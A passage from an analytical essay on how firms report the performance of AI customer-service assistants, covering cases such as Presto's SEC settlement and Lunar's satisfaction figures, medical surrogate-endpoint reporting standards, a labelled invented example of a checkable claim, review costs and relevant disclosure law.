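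Much of the human work took place away from the restaurants. Bloomberg had reported in December 2023 that, according to Presto's filings, remote workers in places such as the Philippines helped with more than 70% of orders. Suppose that restaurant staff step in on 5 of 100 orders and remote workers help with 70. The system then completes 95% of orders without restaurant staff but at most 30% without any human help. The first figure helps a restaurant owner decide how many staff to schedule. The second is more useful to an investor, because Presto had to pay the remote workers and would need more of them as it expanded.

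The effect on diners may have been small or even positive, since human correction makes orders more likely to be right. Presto's statements were therefore misleading about the technology and its costs, but not necessarily about its benefit to users. The company settled without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC imposed no fine, taking into account Presto's cooperation, corrective steps and financial condition.

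This case has stronger evidence of a misleading claim than the others because the SEC could compel Presto to hand over internal records. Outsiders who compare public statements can usually find only a change in wording or a missing definition.

### Lunar's comparison with human agents

The choice of comparison group can affect even an undisputed claim, such as one made by the technology chief of Lunar, a Nordic digital bank. Andersen (2026) interviewed him, Rolf Njor Jensen, in *Kunderna gillar AI:s bemötande bättre än det mänskliga* ("Customers like the AI's manner better than the human one"). Njor Jensen said that 80% of customer sessions end without escalation to a human, and that 70% of those receive the top satisfaction rating, a higher share than when humans answered everything.

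The company compares the sessions that the AI finished alone with all the sessions that humans used to handle. The first group excludes every customer whose problem was too hard for the AI or who asked for a person. If 40% of the escalated sessions get the top rating, the share for the whole service is 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 40% = 64%. If human agents used to achieve 66% across all sessions, the AI's 70% would look like an improvement even though customers as a whole had become slightly less satisfied.

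Lunar's customers may well prefer the AI, which can answer at once and at any hour. The bank could support the headline by comparing ratings across all sessions before and after the change, or by randomly assigning some customers to a human from the start.

### Companies that reported unfavourable results

Some companies publish results that don't help their case. When Nubank reported on five of its agents, it included the one whose self-service rate fell by 1.5 percentage points. Without that agent, every result in the table would have been positive. In the later test of an open-weight model, Nubank's researchers also disclosed the model's frequent lookup failures in simulated conversations and the possible fall in tNPS.

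These disclosures make Nubank's favourable figures easier to trust. Nubank's researchers were writing for other engineers, who expect to see failures and can learn from them. A press office has less reason to report failures, so the company may be more selective in an announcement than in a technical paper.

Zendesk's warning to customers about its looser resolution count, described earlier, is a different kind of good disclosure. The company kept the stricter count for billing, so a customer whose resolution rate jumped in May 2026 could tell from the bill whether the agent had improved.

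## What a checkable performance claim contains

A performance claim is checkable if someone outside the firm could tell if it were wrong. Outsiders can't check Klarna's figure of 25% fewer repeat inquiries, because the company published it without a definition. Firms could copy several of medicine's safeguards against vague and selective reporting, although some have worked much less well in practice than intended.

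### Declaring that a measure is a surrogate

In 2024 an international team published two checklists for trials whose main outcome is a surrogate. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* adds nine items to the standard checklist for trial plans. CONSORT-Surrogate, which Manyara and colleagues present, adds 11 items to the checklist for published results. The table combines the two and adapts each item to a firm that reports repeat contact for an AI assistant. (CONSORT-Surrogate counts the first row as two items, one for the abstract and one for the introduction.)

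| What researchers state | Where | What a firm would state |
|---|---|---|
| That the main outcome is a surrogate, and which outcome it replaces | Plan and report | Repeat contact stands in for solved problems |
| Why they use a surrogate | Plan and report | Checking every case would cost too much |
| Which other surrogates they considered | Plan | Why it chose repeat contact over ratings |
| Evidence that the surrogate is valid, including in this setting | Plan and report | Past tests that measured both repeat contact and solved problems, and how similar those changes were |
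| Whether they chose the sample size to show an effect large enough to predict a benefit | Plan and report | The smallest fall in repeat contact that predicts more solved problems |
| The effect on each part of a combined outcome | Report | Separate figures for everything in a "quality score" |
| What the result means, given the surrogate's validity and the treatment's risks | Report | How sure it is that users are better off |
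| Whether the trial could detect harms | Plan and report | Whether it followed customers long enough to see late fees and complaints |
| Plans to confirm the result on the true endpoint | Plan and report | When it will publish the share of problems solved |
| Whether participants knew that the trial used a surrogate | Plan and report | Whether customers in the test knew what it measured |
| Who can use the data on both outcomes | Plan and report | Who can reanalyse its records |

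The item on validity is the most demanding. In trials of a drug that lowers parathyroid hormone, the investigators justified using the hormone as a surrogate by citing studies in which people with very high levels died more often. Manyara and colleagues judge this insufficient because it is only an individual-level association. They contrast it with a trial of renal denervation, which treats high blood pressure by disabling nerves near the kidneys. Its surrogate, blood pressure, is supported by 123 drug trials with 613,815 participants. Even so, in their model wording for that trial, they add that more evidence is needed before assuming the link holds for a procedure. A firm that had validated repeat contact as a surrogate on small prompt edits would need to add a similar warning when it replaced human agents with AI.

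Researchers can satisfy both checklists without improving their trials, because they only have to state clearly what they did. A firm could also comply by writing that it has no evidence linking repeat contact to solved problems. That admission would still help readers, who currently have to guess. But a checklist does little if nobody enforces it, as the COMPare team found with the main CONSORT guidelines.

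### Naming the measures in advance

The standard checklists that these two extend already cover dated plans, declared changes, and results with confidence intervals for every planned outcome. Before launching an assistant, a firm could write a similar dated plan on one page that defines each measure, gives its time window, and marks one measure as primary. If the firm later shortened the window for repeat contact from 14 days to 7, it would disclose the change, explain why, state whether anyone had already seen the results, and report the results for both windows if possible.

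Trial researchers register their plans publicly, but a firm may not want competitors to know about a launch. It could instead lodge its plan with an auditor, or publish a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the plan's text. The hash doesn't reveal the plan, but once the firm releases the plan, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the text hasn't changed. The firm would also have to commit to releasing every plan it lodged or hashed, so that it couldn't prepare several and reveal only the most convenient.

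### Accepting a surrogate provisionally

Sometimes waiting for the true endpoint would do more harm than acting on a surrogate. The FDA created accelerated approval for such cases in 1992, during the AIDS crisis. Under this program, the agency can approve a drug for a serious condition if the drug improves a surrogate that is "reasonably likely" to predict a clinical benefit. The manufacturer must then run a confirmatory trial, and the FDA can withdraw the approval if the trial fails.

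A firm could make claims on the same terms. It would announce that repeat contact had fallen, label this provisional evidence of better service, and give a date by which it would publish the share of problems solved. If that share hadn't risen, the firm would withdraw the claim as prominently as it had made it.

In *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025) modelled the effects of early access on about 179,000 older Americans covered by Medicare, the public health insurer. They estimate that these patients gained 76,164 years of life in total, or about five months each on average. Three of the 90 approvals accounted for 68% of the gain, while 41 brought no gain and four appear to have shortened lives.

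Manufacturers have often been late with the confirmatory trials. According to RAPS, a professional society for drug regulation professionals, a study of 177 such trials found that 54% missed their due date. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) cites a 2022 government report on 104 drugs with incomplete trials, 35 of which were behind their original schedule. RAPS also reports FDA figures showing that most post-approval studies are on schedule, but those figures include many studies unrelated to accelerated approval.

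Even finished trials have often not shown whether a drug helps patients, because the FDA accepted another surrogate as confirmation. By late 2024 it had converted 51 of the 90 approvals that Naci and colleagues examined to regular approval, but only 25 of the 51 had evidence that patients lived longer. Of the other 39, 16 had left the market and 23 were still awaiting confirmation. A separate study of 46 cancer approvals from 2013 to 2017 found that the FDA had converted 63% of them, although only 43% had shown a clinical benefit (American Association for Cancer Research, 2024).

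Some of the unconfirmed drugs may still work, since the figures show only how often the promised evidence failed to appear. Kaltenboeck and colleagues point out that patients in the control group often receive the new drug once their cancer progresses, which can hide an effect on survival. Other drugs had been tested only in trials that lacked a control group or were too recent to show a difference in survival.

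*Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* examined 102 cancer approvals that the FDA eventually converted to regular approval, and found that the drugs with the greatest benefit tended to be converted soonest. Readers could likewise treat a firm's overdue follow-up as a reason for caution, but not as proof of failure.

### What the recent reforms changed

In late 2022 Congress gave the FDA the power to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval. Manufacturers must now report progress every 180 days instead of once a year, and the FDA has a faster procedure for withdrawing drugs. In January 2025 the agency proposed that a trial should count as under way only if it has a realistic completion date, evidence of progress towards it, and patients already enrolling. Al-Faruque (2025), in *Accelerated approval*, describes these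 conditions as a way to hold manufacturers more accountable. FDA's *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025) is a draft marked not for implementation. In May 2026 Clinical Leader (2026), a trade publication, noted that the agency had not published final guidance on its wider accelerated approval framework either.

Early signs suggest that accelerated approvals of cancer drugs are being resolved faster. Kaltenboeck and colleagues report that the FDA withdrew six of these approvals between 1999 and 2021 and 25 since then. The average time to full approval fell from 4.3 years in 1992–2013 to 2.3 years in 2014–2024, and the average time to withdrawal fell from 9.5 years to 3.2. The law can't explain most of this, since much of the later period came before it. The averages may also make recent years look faster than they were. If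 they group drugs by the date of accelerated approval, a drug approved in 2022 is counted only if it was fully approved or withdrawn within about two years, so the slowest cases are missing.

Manufacturers told Kaltenboeck and colleagues that patients are easier to recruit when trials start earlier, because fewer are willing to join once they can get the drug without risking being assigned to the control group. A firm faces the same difficulty once it has moved everyone to the assistant and let its human agents go, because it has no control group left. METR had a similar problem when developers refused to work without AI. A firm that promises a later check should therefore start the comparison before it completes the rollout.

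A provisional claim also needs a threshold that the firm sets in advance. In 2016 the FDA granted accelerated approval to Exondys 51, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, in which the body makes almost none of the muscle protein dystrophin. Key FDA staff thought treatment would have to raise dystrophin to at least 10% of the normal level to be reasonably likely to help, but patients in the trials had reached less than 1%. By April 2026 the deadline for confirmatory data had passed, and the manufacturer still hadn't produced them.

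Finally, the duty to confirm a surrogate result doesn't always apply. RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* describes a 2026 study of adult cancer drugs, which found that most approvals over two decades were regular approvals that extended existing drugs to new uses on the basis of surrogates. Those approvals weren't provisional, so they didn't carry the duty. Company claims usually don't either, since a firm that announces a fall in handle time rarely promises to check anything later.

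### The contents of a claim

Together with the evidence on how company metrics mislead, these safeguards suggest six things that a claim should contain:

1. The population, including which customers and problems the firm excluded.
2. The comparison, preferably with customers whom the firm assigned at random. If it couldn't randomise, it should match similar cases and explain what it matched on.
3. The definition and time window of each measure, including how it treats customers who stop writing.
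4. Evidence that the proxy predicts user benefit for this kind of change.
5. Results for every measure that the firm named in advance, with confidence intervals.
6. A later check of a random sample, to see whether the firm had solved the customers' problems.

Suppose a firm reports "25% fewer repeat inquiries". A checkable version of this claim might read as follows, with every detail and number invented for illustration.

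> From 1 March to 30 April, we randomly assigned 80,000 customers who contacted us about orders, refunds or payments to start with either our AI assistant or a human agent, 40,000 to each. We excluded reports of fraud, which made up 9% of contacts. We counted customers who moved from the assistant to a human in the assistant's group. We filed our list of measures with our auditor on 20 February and have not changed it. Our primary measure was the share of problems solved after 30 days. Reviewers who did not know which group a customer was in checked the accounts of 6,000 randomly chosen customers from each group. We have no earlier tests showing that repeat contact predicts solved problems when an AI replaces a human.

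| Measure | Assistant | Human | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem solved after 30 days | 81.0% | 80.0% | +1.0 points (−0.4 to 2.4) |
| Contact about the same issue within 14 days, by any channel | 12.0% | 16.0% | −4.0 points (−4.5 to −3.5) |
| Customer's total time in contact, including handoffs | 7.1 minutes | 11.4 minutes | −4.3 minutes (−4.4 to −4.2) |
| Satisfied after 7 days (30% of each group replied) | 74% | 74% | 0 points (−1.1 to 1.1) |
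| Upheld complaints within 90 days | 0.30% | 0.25% | +0.05 points (−0.02 to 0.12) |

The old headline is still true, since a fall from 16% to 12% is a 25% drop, but a reader can now see that customers saved about four minutes each and that the firm didn't clearly solve more of their problems. More customers may also have given up in the assistant's group. If customers with solved problems never write again about the same issue, then 7% of customers in that group (19% − 12%) had an unsolved problem and didn't come back, compared with 4% in the human group (20% − 16%). The firm should find out why the assistant's figure is higher.

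A press release could summarise this in two sentences: "Customers spent four minutes less and contacted us again less often. We did not find a clear change in the share of problems solved." The details could go on a linked page.

### What it would cost

Firms can object that checking solved problems is too expensive. The cost depends mainly on how small a difference they want to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 80% to 82% of problems solved, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

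n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.82 × 0.18) ÷ 0.02² ≈ 6,000 users

The firm would therefore check about 12,000 cases. At five minutes each, the review would take 1,000 hours and cost $40,000, assuming $40 an hour. Klarna reported saving $60 million, which is 1,500 times that cost. It already inspects 5,000 interactions a week, and at that pace the check would take less than three weeks.

Reviewers' mistakes increase the number of users needed. If reviewers misjudge one case in ten, in either direction, true rates of 80% and 82% will look like 74% and 75.6%. The apparent difference shrinks from 2 points to 1.6, so each group needs about 11,500 users. It may be cheaper to have a program read the outcome from the customer's account where possible and use reviewers only for cases the account doesn't settle.

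The objection is stronger for small firms. A firm that receives 500 contacts a month would need two years to collect 12,000 cases. In six months it could detect a rise of about 4 points, which takes roughly 1,450 users per group. It could publish a result with a wide interval and describe it as inconclusive. It could also rely on its vendor, which could pool tests from many small clients that use the same agent, but buyers would then need to know whether those clients had similar customers and problems.

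### Trade secrets and products that keep changing

A firm can publish everything in the invented claim without revealing its prompts, its model or its customers' data. Fin and Zendesk already publish their rules for counting resolutions. Some details should stay private, such as exactly which refund requests the assistant approves automatically, because they could help fraudsters. An independent auditor could inspect those details and publish only whether they support the claim.

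Firms probably worry more that they will look worse than their rivals. If one vendor reports that its agent solves 60% of problems after a 30-day check, and another reports an 80% resolution rate that counts silent customers as resolved, a hurried buyer may choose the second. A single firm therefore has little incentive to be the first to report checked results. Buyers could change this more effectively by demanding the same check from every bidder than by appealing to honesty.

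The objection about fast-changing products is more serious. A firm may change its prompts every week and its model every few months, so a 30-day follow-up can describe a version that no longer exists. But if the firm has validated a proxy for one class of changes, it can reuse the proxy for later changes in that class. If it makes 200 prompt edits a year and needs about 1,800 checked cases per edit to detect differences of 5 points, it needs about 360,000 checked cases a year.

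| Approach | Checked cases per year |
|---|---|
| Check solved problems for all 200 edits | 360,000 |
| Validate the proxy on 20 edits | 36,000 |
| Audit a random 10% of the other 180 edits | 32,400 |
| Validation and audits together | 68,400 |

Reusing the proxy would cut the number of checks by about four-fifths at best. The proxy may fail its validation, and even a good one can't be used to judge edits whose effect on it is below the surrogate threshold. The random audits guard against the drift described earlier.

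This argument does not apply to first launches, because a firm replacing human agents with an AI assistant has no earlier changes of that kind with which to validate a proxy. These launches also produce the most widely publicised claims. However, a firm makes such a change only once or twice, so it can feasibly check directly whether problems were solved.

### What the law already requires

US securities rules come closest to requiring several items on the list. SEC guidance on performance metrics, published in the Federal Register (2020), covers the part of a listed company's reports in which management discusses its results. The SEC generally expects the company to define each metric there, explain the calculation, and state why the metric is useful to investors and how management uses it. If the company changes its method, it should consider disclosing the differences, the reasons and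 the effects on the figures. It should also consider whether to recalculate earlier figures using the new method.

These rules would have helped with a change like Zendesk's new way of counting resolutions, which could raise a client's resolution rate even if its agent hadn't improved. A listed company that reported such a rate and thought it important to investors would have to consider recalculating its earlier rates. The SEC also wrote that reported metrics "should not deviate materially" from those management uses to run the business, which limits a company's ability to choose flattering ones.

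The guidance has gaps. Much of it lists what a company should consider, and only to the extent that the information is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. It applies specifically to management's discussion of results, as the law firm blog Cooley PubCo (2020) points out, so a press release about an assistant can fall outside it. SEC staff do sometimes ask about metrics published outside formal reports. In a letter reproduced by JD Supra, they asked a company either to discuss the subscriber and user figures from its earnings calls in its formal reports or to explain why this wasn't necessary. The company agreed to add comparative figures. But the SEC protects investors, so a company can comply fully without showing that a metric tracks user benefit.

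Under a 1984 policy, the US Federal Trade Commission requires advertisers to have a "reasonable basis" for objective claims before they publish them. How much evidence they need depends on factors such as the harm a false claim would do and the cost of testing the claim. An advertiser that mentions a particular kind of evidence, such as a test, must have evidence of that kind. A vendor that tells buyers its agent resolves 80% of queries would therefore need data to support the figure. It wouldn't have to publish the data, so a claim can be lawful even if no reader can check it.

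Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, courts and authorities can require a trader to produce evidence for a factual claim made to consumers. The UK's advertising code requires marketers to hold documentary evidence before they publish an objective claim. Since April 2025, the UK's competition authority has been able to fine firms that mislead consumers up to 10% of their worldwide turnover without first going to court.

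Newer rules on AI and customer service mostly address other problems. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. A Spanish law of December 2025 requires large companies to answer 95% of service calls within three minutes and to let callers speak to a person. Quick access to a person protects customers, but a company could meet the three-minute target with an assistant that answers at once and solves few of their problems.

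### Whether broader reporting is enough

Some researchers want firms to report more aspects of performance. In *The Measurement Imbalance in Agentic AI Evaluation Undermines Industry Productivity Claims*, Jafari Meimandi, Aránguiz-Dias and colleagues (2025) reviewed 84 academic and industry papers that evaluate AI agents. They found technical measures in 83% of the papers and human-centred ones, such as trust and usability, in 30%. Only 5% measured anything over time. They propose scoring each system on technical performance, human factors, stability over time and fit with its setting.

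The general point is sound, and the lack of measurement over time matters most for user benefit. But several of the figures are inconsistent. Jafari Meimandi and colleagues report human-centred measures in 57% of industry papers and 34% of academic ones, but in only 30% of all papers. An overall share can't be lower than the share in both groups that make it up. The technical figures have the same problem, with 87% and 96% in the two groups but 83% overall. Technical measures are probably still the most common, but the size of the imbalance is uncertain.

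The paper's figures on failed deployments have weaker support. Jafari Meimandi and colleagues write that repeat contacts, net promoter scores or abandoned shopping carts "routinely worsen by 15–40%", and that returns are often less than 25% of forecasts. They cite the same source for both, the consultancy McKinsey's report *The economic potential of generative AI*. That report is about what AI could add to the economy, so it is unlikely to contain measurements of how deployed systems fell short. They also cite it for firms' claims of double-digit productivity gains. The experiments described earlier don't fit a routine worsening either, since repeat contact fell at T-Tech and didn't clearly change in either of Alibaba's tests. The 15–40% range is therefore a poor basis for firms to estimate their own risk.

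The proposed scoring method could also hide the failures it is meant to reveal. Jafari Meimandi and colleagues suggest a weighted average of the four scores, with example weights of 0.3 for technical performance, 0.25 for human factors, 0.2 for stability and 0.25 for fit. Their example system scores 0.9 on technical performance but only 0.2 on human factors and stability, and they give its total as 0.55. That total requires a fit score of about 0.76, which they don't state. A system that scored 0.55 on everything would get the same total, although users would have a very different experience.

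Adding measures gives a firm more results to choose from. The firm should therefore name one primary measure in advance, publish the rest separately, and report harms on their own so that a gain in speed can't cancel them out.
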